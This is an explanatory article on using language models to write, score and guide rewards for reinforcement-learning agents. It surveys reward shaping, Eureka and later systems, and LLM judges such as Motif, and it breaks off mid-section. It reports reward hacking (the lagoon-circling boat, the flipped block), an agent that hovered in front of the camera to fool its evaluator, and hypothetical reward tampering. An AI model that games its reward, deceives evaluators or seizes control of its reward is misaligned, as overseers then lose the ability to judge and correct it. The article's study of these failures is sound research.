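# Language models as guides for reinforcement-learning agents: reward design, policy priors and what happens when the agent outgrows them

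## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and where a language model comes in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment, such as a game or a simulated or real robot, and after each action it receives a numerical reward based on rules that somebody has to choose. It gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward.

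In recent years researchers have handed part of that job to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind chatbots. An LLM can write the rule that computes the reward, score what the agent did, or suggest what the agent should try first. The agent is usually a separate network that practises on its own, often for many thousands of attempts, and it may learn to do things the LLM can neither do nor reliably judge.

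### An arm, a box and a target

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table to a target point. The task is simple enough to show every part of a reinforcement-learning problem.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position and motion of the box. An *action* is a small command, here mainly three numbers for where the gripper should go next. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The *reward* in this task is 0 at each time step when the box is within a set tolerance of the target, and −1 otherwise.

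The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues set it at 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 36 per cent of one that arrives now. An arm that never got the box to the target would have a return approaching −50. The learning algorithm searches only for the policy with the highest expected return, so the reward has to reflect everything the designers care about.

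To find a good policy, the agent must also try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. In the box task, exploration came from random noise added to the current policy's actions.

### Why the reward is the hard part

A reward for success alone matches what the designers want, but it is *sparse*. An arm moving at random seldom gets the box to the target, so nearly every attempt yields the same sequence of −1s, which gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one action to another. With this reward, the plain algorithm failed at pushing the box and at two related tasks, sliding a puck and lifting the box into the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues show the problem in a simpler task, where each action flips one bit in a string and the reward stays at −1 until the string matches a target. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, and a standard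 algorithm could solve the task only for strings of up to 13 bits.

Success-only rewards sometimes work. Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024) cites the program that mastered Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. But a game of Go always ends in a result, so the program always gets some signal. When OpenAI tried the same kind of reward for the team video game Dota 2, the agent learned about ten times more slowly than with a richer reward and partly stalled midway.

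The main point of the box experiments was to show a way to learn more from a sparse reward. After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as if the place where the box ended up had been the target. With this method the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. *RoboBallet* (2025), a project on planning for several robots at once, found that the method did about as well as a well-tuned hand-written reward. But it needs a task in which one outcome can replace another as the goal, and it is hard to see what could replace "drive considerately".

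The more common remedy is *reward shaping*, which means rewarding the agent for partial progress. For the box, the obvious choice is to reward the agent for bringing it closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several formulas of this kind, and the agent solved none of the tasks with any of them. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. The researchers suggest this happened because an arm that cannot yet push precisely will often knock the box the wrong way and be penalised, and leaving the box alone avoids the penalty.

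More elaborate rewards can work, but people have to write them, watch the result and revise them. When Sony's researchers trained an agent to play the driving game Gran Turismo, they began by rewarding progress round the track. According to Mathewson, the agent would settle behind a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision, so the team added a separate reward for overtaking.

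Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 people with training in the field an hour each to set up an agent for a small grid world. The agent has to stay fed for as many steps as it can, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed, thirsty or not. Even so, 53 per cent of the participants chose numbers whose best policy was not the intended one in every layout of the grid.

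One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step and avoids the penalties of walking to the food. The rewards look sensible as a ranking of situations, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Most participants made the same kind of mistake by rating how good each situation was instead of considering how rewards would accumulate.

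Nearly all of the 30 participants were students, and the study used a single toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to professional teams. Still, participants had only four numbers to choose. Shaping was also unnecessary, since every available algorithm could learn the task from a success-only reward, but almost all of the participants shaped their rewards.

### The boat race

The best-known case of a misdirected reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, and trained an agent on the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,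 timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down; here, it is to win the race. The *proxy reward* is the reward that the agent actually trains on, here the score. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this to the misspecified task and not to the learning algorithm, which worked as designed. They add that rewards for an end result can fail in the same way. In a Lego-stacking task, the designers wanted the agent to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of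 the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy is a reasonable guide to the true objective within a range of familiar behaviour, but pursuing the proxy takes the agent outside that range, where it does worse at that objective. The boat fits this definition well. People who are trying to race presumably score higher when they race better, so comparing score with racing in human play would have given little reason to worry about the lagoon.

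*Goal misgeneralisation* can look like reward hacking from the outside, but it has a different cause. The agent learns a goal that fits the training reward and differs from the intended goal in new situations. Suppose that the reward for the box task is perfect, but that in every training episode the target happens to lie at the left edge of the table. An arm that has learned to push the box left will earn exactly as much as an arm that has learned to push it to the target. Move the target to the right, and the first arm will push the box to the wrong side with all its skill intact. (Andrychowicz and colleagues placed box and target at random, which guards against this particular mistake.)

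One way to tell the two failures apart is to compute the reward in the situation where things went wrong. The boat scores high while circling, so a better reward function would have stopped it. The arm scores badly because its reward function was already correct, so it needed more varied training rather than a better reward function.

### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

OpenAI suggested one remedy for the boat's behaviour, which was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing because races usually have that goal. The post also warned that the inference could go wrong. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in the training games, an agent might treat it as minor even where the consequences are more serious. LLMs now bring roughly this kind of common sense, drawn from text, and the same warning applies to them.

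In *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) classify the uses of an LLM in training by its role, from translating instructions to simulating the environment. An LLM can guide what the agent learns to do in three ways. First, it can write the reward as code. For the box, it would read a description of the task and of the simulator's variables, then write a function that combines, say, the distance from gripper to box with the distance from box to target. Eureka, a well-known example, has the LLM revise its code after each round of training. Second, the LLM can read an account of an attempt and score it directly, so no one has to write a reward formula. Third, it can propose actions, such as moving the gripper behind the box before pushing. Training can then pull the agent towards those proposals, which serve as a *policy prior*, a probability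 distribution over actions. According to *LaGO* (2026), methods of this third kind have mostly used text or short lists of actions, neither of which suits an arm that moves by continuous amounts.

Reward code and scores from an LLM determine what the agent is trained to achieve, unless they add a reward whose mathematical form leaves the best policy unchanged. Actions proposed by an LLM affect where the agent starts exploring, and if their influence fades during training, a bad proposal may do no more than slow learning.

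In each case the LLM contributes general knowledge about what a task involves, what order its steps come in and what people would count as doing it properly, but it has no experience of the particular environment. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is a reasonable reply in conversation but no use if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot work one. Their system, SayCan, multiplied two numbers for each of the robot's skills and chose the skill with the highest product. The first was the LLM's probability that the skill was a useful next step. The second was an estimate, learned by reinforcement learning, of the chance that the robot would succeed at it from its current state. On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, this nearly doubled performance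 over versions without the second number.

An LLM that can run the simulator and read the training logs is less cut off from the environment than those 2022 models were, but the gap remains. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, still list the lack of direct interaction among the reasons not to rely on an LLM throughout training, along with invented facts and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. The agent also gets far more practice at its task than the LLM does, and the arm in the box experiments made at least 160,000 attempts.

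### Three senses of outgrowing

With that much practice an agent can outgrow its guide, but the phrase covers three quite different things.

The agent may become more skilled than the LLM. This is usually the purpose of training, since there would be little reason to train an agent if the LLM could already do the job. Nourzad and Joe-Wong plan for this by reducing the LLM's influence as training goes on, and the agent's policy eventually surpasses the advice it started from. A more skilled agent may also surprise people. In a famous example from Go, AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The surprise was welcome because AlphaGo's reward was for winning.

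The agent may also reach situations where the LLM's reward or advice is wrong. People's rewards have the same weakness. In the grid world of Booth and colleagues, 83 per cent of participants had written rewards that were valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent had written rewards that were valid when they lay in opposite corners. Training can expose an agent to new situations too, because the states it visits change as its policy changes. Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied this for reward models, which are networks that learn a reward from data. They found that a model with a small error on its data can still produce a policy with large *regret*, meaning it falls far short of the best policy available, mainly because training shifts the agent's behaviour away from the data. They also proved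 that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case.

A more capable agent is more likely to exploit a flawed reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a task is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designers meant. An agent can therefore behave well under a flawed reward while it is not very capable.

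Finally, the agent may become able to resist or evade correction. A wrong reward can be fixed as long as somebody notices the fault and is able to change it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that every reward is physically stored, in a computer or in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world could in principle alter it there. They call this *reward tampering*. Their hypothetical examples are a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, and a very advanced system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value.

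A box-pushing arm in a sealed simulator can't do anything like that, but a much milder version of the problem has already appeared in simulation. An agent trained to grasp objects from human judgments of its attempts learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the evaluator to be grasping. More feedback can correct this behaviour if the evaluator eventually notices the trick. An LLM that scores behaviour from images or written accounts also relies on how the behaviour appears. Researchers disagree about whether an LLM could keep guiding an agent more capable than itself.

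## Language models that write reward functions as code

The reward function for a simulated robot is usually a short program that reads variables the simulator already holds. An LLM can write such a program quickly, and training can then run it tens of millions of times without calling the LLM again. People can also read and edit the program, which is much harder when the reward function is a neural network.

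Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind, uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Many later systems copy its loop or change one step of it.

### The Eureka loop

Eureka gives an LLM a sentence describing the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, but no existing reward code. The LLM writes 16 separate reward programs. Some of them crash, but in every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

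For each working program, the system trains an agent from scratch and scores it with a *success metric*, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function. People supply this metric along with the task. In tasks with a pair of robot hands, for example, it records only whether the hands succeeded. The LLM receives the scores but not the code that computes them.

The highest-scoring program goes back into the LLM's prompt with a record of its training. Every reward program has to output its terms separately, so the record can list the value of each term at regular intervals, next to the metric. The record may show that one term never changed, which the LLM couldn't learn from the score alone. The LLM then writes 16 variations on the winning program.

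```
given: task description, simulator code, success metric F
best_score = −infinity

repeat 5 times:
    ask the LLM for 16 reward programs
    for each program R that runs without error:
        train a new agent from scratch on R
        score(R) = F(trained agent)
    R* = the program with the highest score
    if score(R*) > best_score:
        best_program, best_score = R*, score(R*)
    add R* and its training record to the prompt

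return best_program
```

One search takes up to 80 training runs, and the researchers ran five searches for each task. This was practical only because their simulator runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on graphics chips.

### Inside a reward program

One example in the paper is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified notation, the revised program looks like this:

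```
turn = exp(−30 × rotation_error)
near = exp(−10 × distance from object to closest fingertip)
if spin_speed > 0.5:
    spin = exp(−5 × (spin_speed − 0.5))
else:
    spin = 0
reward = 0.5 × turn + 0.3 × near − 0.2 × spin
```

The exponentials convert an error into a score between 0 and 1. `turn` is 1 when the rotation error is zero and 0.05 when the error is 0.1. The LLM first wrote 20 where the program now has 30, which would give 0.14 for the same error, so the edit ties the reward more closely to exact alignment. The `near` term rewards the hand for keeping a fingertip close to the object. In the first draft, this term added the distance itself to the reward, which would have rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away.

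The `spin` term, which is new in the revision, looks like a mistake. The original code labels it a penalty on angular velocity, but it shrinks as the object spins faster, when it ought to grow. It subtracts 0.2 from the reward per step just above the threshold, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. No part of the loop is designed to catch such a mistake, because the loop evaluates a program only by the agent it produces, and an agent can score well despite an odd term.

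### What Eureka achieved in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten different robots and compared its rewards with those that the tasks' expert designers had written. They report that Eureka beat the experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of the 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29.

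The researchers kept training settings that other people had tuned for the expert rewards, which favoured those rewards in the comparison. But Eureka had the advantage of trying hundreds of programs per task and keeping whichever scored best on the same metric used for the comparison.

When the LLM received only the metric's values rather than the full training record, average performance on the first group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 programs, with revision in between, did better than a single round of 32. Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still outperformed them. The researchers suggest that people generally know which variables belong in a reward but are less good at combining them. The grid-world study by Booth and colleagues is consistent with this.

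Eureka was used to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen continuously. The hand was first trained to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had written, and then trained with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Agents trained on only one of these stages could not complete a single full cycle. In this case the agent clearly outgrew the LLM in skill, since LLMs are poor at producing low-level motor commands and GPT-4 only had to describe in code what counts as progress.

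### How much the language model writes, and who checks it

A few months before Eureka, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the LLM a much narrower job. People wrote a fixed list of reward terms, and the LLM filled in the numbers. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far a quantity is from its target ψᵢ, the function nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty that is never negative, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. When the task is to make a robot dog raise its body, for instance, rᵢ is the body's current height minus the desired height. One LLM call describes the motion in words by filling in a template, and another converts the description into targets and weights.

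This system uses a planner instead of training an agent. The planner repeatedly works out the best short sequence of movements under the current reward, so a user can see the result at once and ask for changes. The method reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks, against 50 per cent for a system in which the LLM combined ready-made skills. But the LLM can specify only behaviour that the list of terms can express. When Ma and colleagues built a version for their own tasks, it performed much worse than Eureka on the harder ones, even though they gave it pieces of the expert rewards.

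*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets the LLM write free-form code, as Eureka does, but relies on people to judge the outcome. The LLM receives a compact description of the environment as a set of Python classes, and sometimes a solved example from a similar task. It then writes a shaped, or *dense*, reward with terms for steps such as reaching an object and grasping it. When the code crashed, the researchers returned the error message to the LLM, and this cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on this code did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert rewards. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, including a backflip, with success rates of 94 to 100 per cent, as judged by the researchers from videos.

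After training, a user can watch the agent and comment in ordinary language. When Xie and colleagues asked a four-legged robot to lie down, it did so upside down. The instruction had not specified an orientation, and one sentence of feedback fixed the problem. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent, although reward programs that started out worse improved less. This method works when a person can see what is wrong, and critics doubt that it can make much more capable agents safe.

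Both Eureka and Text2Reward have to train an agent before they learn anything about a new reward program. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, found a way to skip some of that training. Their system, CARD, keeps recordings of earlier attempts, marked as successes or failures. When the LLM revises the reward, CARD first applies the new program to the old recordings and checks whether

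the lowest average reward per step in any success > the highest average reward per step in any failure.

The averages are per step because successful attempts often end early, so a long failure could collect more total reward. In practice, the system accepts a program if enough of the successes beat the failures. If a program falls short, the system sends it back to the LLM with an explanation and doesn't train an agent on it. CARD makes one LLM request per round for two rounds, while Eureka makes 16 per round for five rounds. CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 tasks.

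The check covers only recorded behaviour, so it can rule out a bad reward but can't show that a reward is safe to optimise.

### Changing the reward while the agent learns

Eureka discards each trained agent and trains a new one from scratch with the next reward. This takes a lot of computation and means a single reward program has to suit both an agent that keeps falling over and one that can already run. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (AAAI 2025), Huang, Chang and colleagues argue for revising the reward and the agent together.

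In their system, ROSKA, each round begins with the best agent from the round before. The LLM writes new reward programs until one of them produces a better agent. Copying the old agent unchanged can backfire, because a network that has settled into one way of behaving may adapt slowly to a new reward, or not at all. ROSKA therefore mixes the old weights with random ones:

θ_mixed = α · θ_best + (1 − α) · θ_random

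With α = 1 the agent keeps everything it has learned, and with α = 0 it starts from scratch, as in Eureka. The system tries several values of α in brief training runs and continues with the most promising one. Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3 per cent on a set of complex robot tasks, using 89 per cent of the data. The improvement in performance is a stronger argument for the method than the modest saving in data.

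This change is useful when an agent outgrows its first reward, because the LLM can write each new reward program for the current agent. But ROSKA still uses a success metric that people supplied to choose the winning pair of reward and agent.

### The success metric sets the goal

Ma and colleagues define the problem that Eureka solves as finding reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the agent trained to maximise R, and F is the success metric. If the LLM writes a term that lowers F, a later round of the search will probably remove it. The search cannot correct an error in F, however, because it ranks reward programs by F and therefore favours any that exploit the error. If OpenAI had used the CoastRunners score as the metric, such a search would have favoured whatever reward best taught the boat to circle in the lagoon.

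Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want, and one of their experiments shows such a gap. A person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described what should change, and the LLM revised the reward from those comments alone. The resulting agent ran slightly slower than the one from the standard loop, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

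The task description and the metric can also disagree, because different people often write them. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a humanoid to stand up and an expert whose code checks whether its torso is above a certain height. A humanoid in mid-jump could pass that check. Heng and colleagues have a second LLM compare the description with the code and reconcile the two before the search begins. If a task has no success code, this LLM writes it, using another task's code as a model. This saves work, but an LLM then writes part of the standard used to judge the other LLM's rewards.

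### From simulation to a real robot

A metric measured in simulation is also a weaker guide if the agent will control real hardware, because a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to favour rewards that leave out safety terms. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in their earlier system and add a safety instruction to the prompt, which asks the LLM to consider smoothness, stability and similar qualities as it writes the reward. Engineers could instead add penalties to a finished reward, but too large a penalty can make a robot so cautious that it hardly moves. Ma, Liang and colleagues expected the LLM to balance the task and safety terms better if it wrote them together.

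DrEureka also has the LLM choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, such as friction and the robot's mass, during training so that the agent does not depend on one exact set of conditions. The system first tests an early agent under many different physics settings to find the limits within which the agent still works. The LLM then picks narrower ranges inside those limits.

The team tested the agents on a small four-legged robot that had to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track. The agent from plain Eureka did not walk at all. Across 16 versions, DrEureka's agents averaged 1.66 metres per second and the best reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for an agent trained with a reward and physics ranges that people had designed. Plain Eureka had neither the safety instruction nor the varied physics, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But an agent trained on DrEureka's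 reward without varied physics still reached 1.21, so much of the improvement over plain Eureka came from the reward.

The robot also learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball with the same method, a task that had no hand-written reward. It stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, and for more than four minutes in outdoor trials with its speed limited.

The safety instruction changes what the LLM writes but not how DrEureka selects a reward function. DrEureka still picks the one whose agent does best on the simulated task, so it can select a reward function with weak safety terms if its agent scores higher. It also has no way to predict which of the 16 final agents will work best on the real robot, so the researchers had to test them all.

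### Letting people choose between videos

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the metric with human choices. In each of five rounds, the LLM writes six reward programs, the system trains an agent on each, and a person picks the best and worst agents from videos of all six. The LLM then receives the two corresponding programs, the values of their terms and a summary of how the favourite has changed between rounds. The person compares 49 pairs of videos in total, nine in each round and four at the end to find the overall winner.

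For most of the paper's results, a computer simulated the human choices using each task's metric. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, the method scored 12.0, against 10.9 for Eureka and 8.5 for the best older method of learning from comparisons, which used 15,000 comparisons. These experiments show that the LLM can improve a reward from rankings alone. They don't show that the method works when no metric is available, because the rankings came from the metric.

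The trials with real people are more relevant, though much smaller. Five volunteers worked on five of the standard tasks and did about as well as the simulated people or slightly worse. According to the researchers, the volunteers' choices improved on unguided reward-writing in three of the five tasks.

Another task was to make a humanoid jump like a real person, which is hard to express as a formula. The agents' most common solution was to lift one leg and push off with the other. That gets the humanoid off the ground, so ranking the agents by jump height would probably have favored it. In the first round, the volunteer chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later agents bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one from unguided reward-writing.

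The method depends on people being able to judge a task by watching it. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because viewers could not tell from the video whether the dog was obeying. People also had to wait several hours in each round while new agents trained.

### Metrics written by the language model

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a method that requires no human evaluation. LEARN-Opt works from a written description of the robot and the task, without the simulator's source code. The LLM writes the reward programs and three evaluators, each with its own measure of success and its own rule for ranking the agents. The evaluators then vote on which reward to keep.

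Cardenoso and Caarls compared it with Eureka on five tasks, running each system ten times with a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano. They scored every final reward function with their own metrics, training agents from four random starting points that the search had not used.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
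|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of time with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Pole on a cart, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |

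LEARN-Opt's best result beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks. On average, though, both systems did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task, so a user who ran either system only once would probably have done better with the original. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that people should run such systems several times and keep the best result.

But in this experiment the researchers chose the best result at the end using their own metrics, so LEARN-Opt's lead over Eureka still depends on a human measure of success. When they let the system use those metrics during the search as well, the four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46.

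### Judging the agent on video

The most recent of these systems, described in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-5 as a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, it reviews videos of each agent, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The reward with the highest average score is carried into the next round, and the explanations guide its revision.

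In one of the tasks, a humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success test checks only whether the package arrives. Eureka, which Lee and colleagues re-ran with GPT-5, produced a humanoid that threw the package. Reward Design Agent's humanoid at first leaned on the package with its torso, which also passed the success test. The model detected from the video that the hands were barely touching the package, and it rewrote the reward to multiply forward progress by the weaker of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing earns nothing unless both hands are on the package. Over five rounds, Reward Design Agent's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

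On 12 tabletop tasks, Reward Design Agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time and Eureka 87 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for hand-written rewards. Eureka therefore still beat hand-written rewards on tasks like these in 2026, at least with a much stronger model than the original GPT-4. On four longer humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent was rated higher than Eureka for following instructions (0.70 against 0.47) but completed the task less often (42 per cent of the time against 52). Some of Eureka's successes were presumably of the package-throwing kind, so Reward Design Agent may have succeeded less often partly because it attempted the task as asked.

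Video analysis accounts for most of the gain in following instructions. On two tasks that the researchers studied more closely, adding it to a Eureka-style loop raised the instruction-following rating from 0.35 to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks added only another 0.02. The rewards for different subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

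The ratings came from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rather than people. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 tend to miss the same faults in a video, the search could keep a bad reward, and GPT-4.1 would still rate the resulting agent highly.

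## Language models that score the agent's behaviour

A reward program needs quantities that a computer can calculate, and some goals don't have any. Most people can recognise stubborn negotiating, for example, but few could write a formula for it. An LLM can often identify it from a transcript, and its classification can serve as the reward.

### A yes or no after each episode

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to score an agent's behaviour. Before training, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives examples of it. After each episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, a short program turns what happened into text. The LLM then receives a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's description or examples, the text of the episode, and a question about whether the agent behaved as the user wanted. A second program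 converts a yes into a reward of 1 and a no into 0, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use these rewards to train the agent.

The researchers used three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, neither side gets anything. The agent had to learn a preference, such as rejecting any offer below 30 per cent. In the matrix games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose between two actions. The LLM had to identify, without examples, the outcomes that met a well-known standard such as equality. The hardest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to adopt a style that the user had illustrated with three sample negotiations.

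*Reward Design with Language Models* compares the LLM's average results with those of a simpler judge. In the matrix games, that judge was the same LLM without any mention of the standard. In the other two tasks, it was a small classifier trained on the same examples.

| Task | LLM's labels correct | Simpler judge's labels correct | Agent trained by LLM | Agent trained by simpler judge | Agent trained on true reward |
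|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than the labels they learned from. An agent has to learn only one acceptable outcome, so it can succeed even if the LLM overlooks another.

The LLM's main advantage was that it needed few examples. With ten labelled offers in the Ultimatum Game, the classifier did about as well as the LLM. With one example and a sentence explaining it, only the LLM stayed accurate. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 per cent. In the negotiation task, the classifier would have needed hundreds more examples to match the LLM.

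Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and to label three negotiations. These users later rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the labels reversed. Agents trained to do the opposite are easy to beat, so the result shows that the labels pushed behaviour in the right direction but gives little evidence of how closely the agents matched the chosen style.

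The judge rewarded only what the user had asked about. Agents trained to be stubborn reached a deal in 82 per cent of negotiations, and in one sample the agent repeated its demand until the talks collapsed and both sides got nothing. A user who wanted a stubborn negotiator presumably also wanted to get some of the books and hats being negotiated over.

### Motif and the Bradley-Terry formula

One LLM call per episode is practical when episodes are short and few, but not in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game from 1987. Winning a game takes tens of thousands of steps or more, and an agent may train for billions. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) therefore had the LLM judge a sample of events in advance and trained a small network to reproduce its judgments.

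The sample came from earlier agents that had trained for a billion steps on the game's score. NetHack displays a short message, such as "You find a hidden door," on 10 to 20 per cent of screens. The researchers treated these messages as captions and gave 500,000 pairs to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They asked it which message showed more progress, giving killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as examples. The LLM could also answer that neither was better.

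Next, the researchers fitted a reward model, which gives each message a number r. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the network currently scores finding a hidden door at 2 and walking into solid stone at 0. Under the formula, the probability that the LLM prefers the door is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the LLM's choice. If the LLM chose the door, this loss is 0.13 and the network barely changes. If it chose the stone, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. If it chose neither, training only moves the scores closer together.

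Only the difference between the numbers matters, so 12 and 10 would give the same probability as 2 and 0. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine which events deserve a positive reward. A large difference also means that the LLM chooses one message very reliably, but that message may not be much more valuable.

In the last stage, the agent trains on rewards from the reward model, with or without the game's own reward added. Klissarov and colleagues first rescaled the model's rewards and set those below the median to zero, to reduce noise. They also divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops. The LLM favoured finding weapons and armour, so the agent kept seeking them out even though it had no action for using them in this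 version of the game.

Agents trained only on the LLM's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. Agents trained on the score rushed down the dungeon and met monsters they weren't ready for, while those trained on the LLM's reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The method also worked on tasks where the game rewards only reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents with a standard bonus for novelty.

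Changing a sentence of the prompt changed the agent's priorities. A prompt that favoured gold produced agents that collected 106 per cent more gold than agents trained with no hints about the game, and a prompt that favoured combat produced agents that made 150 per cent more kills.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the LLM's reward plus the task's own reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but the researchers found that these agents almost never left the first level.

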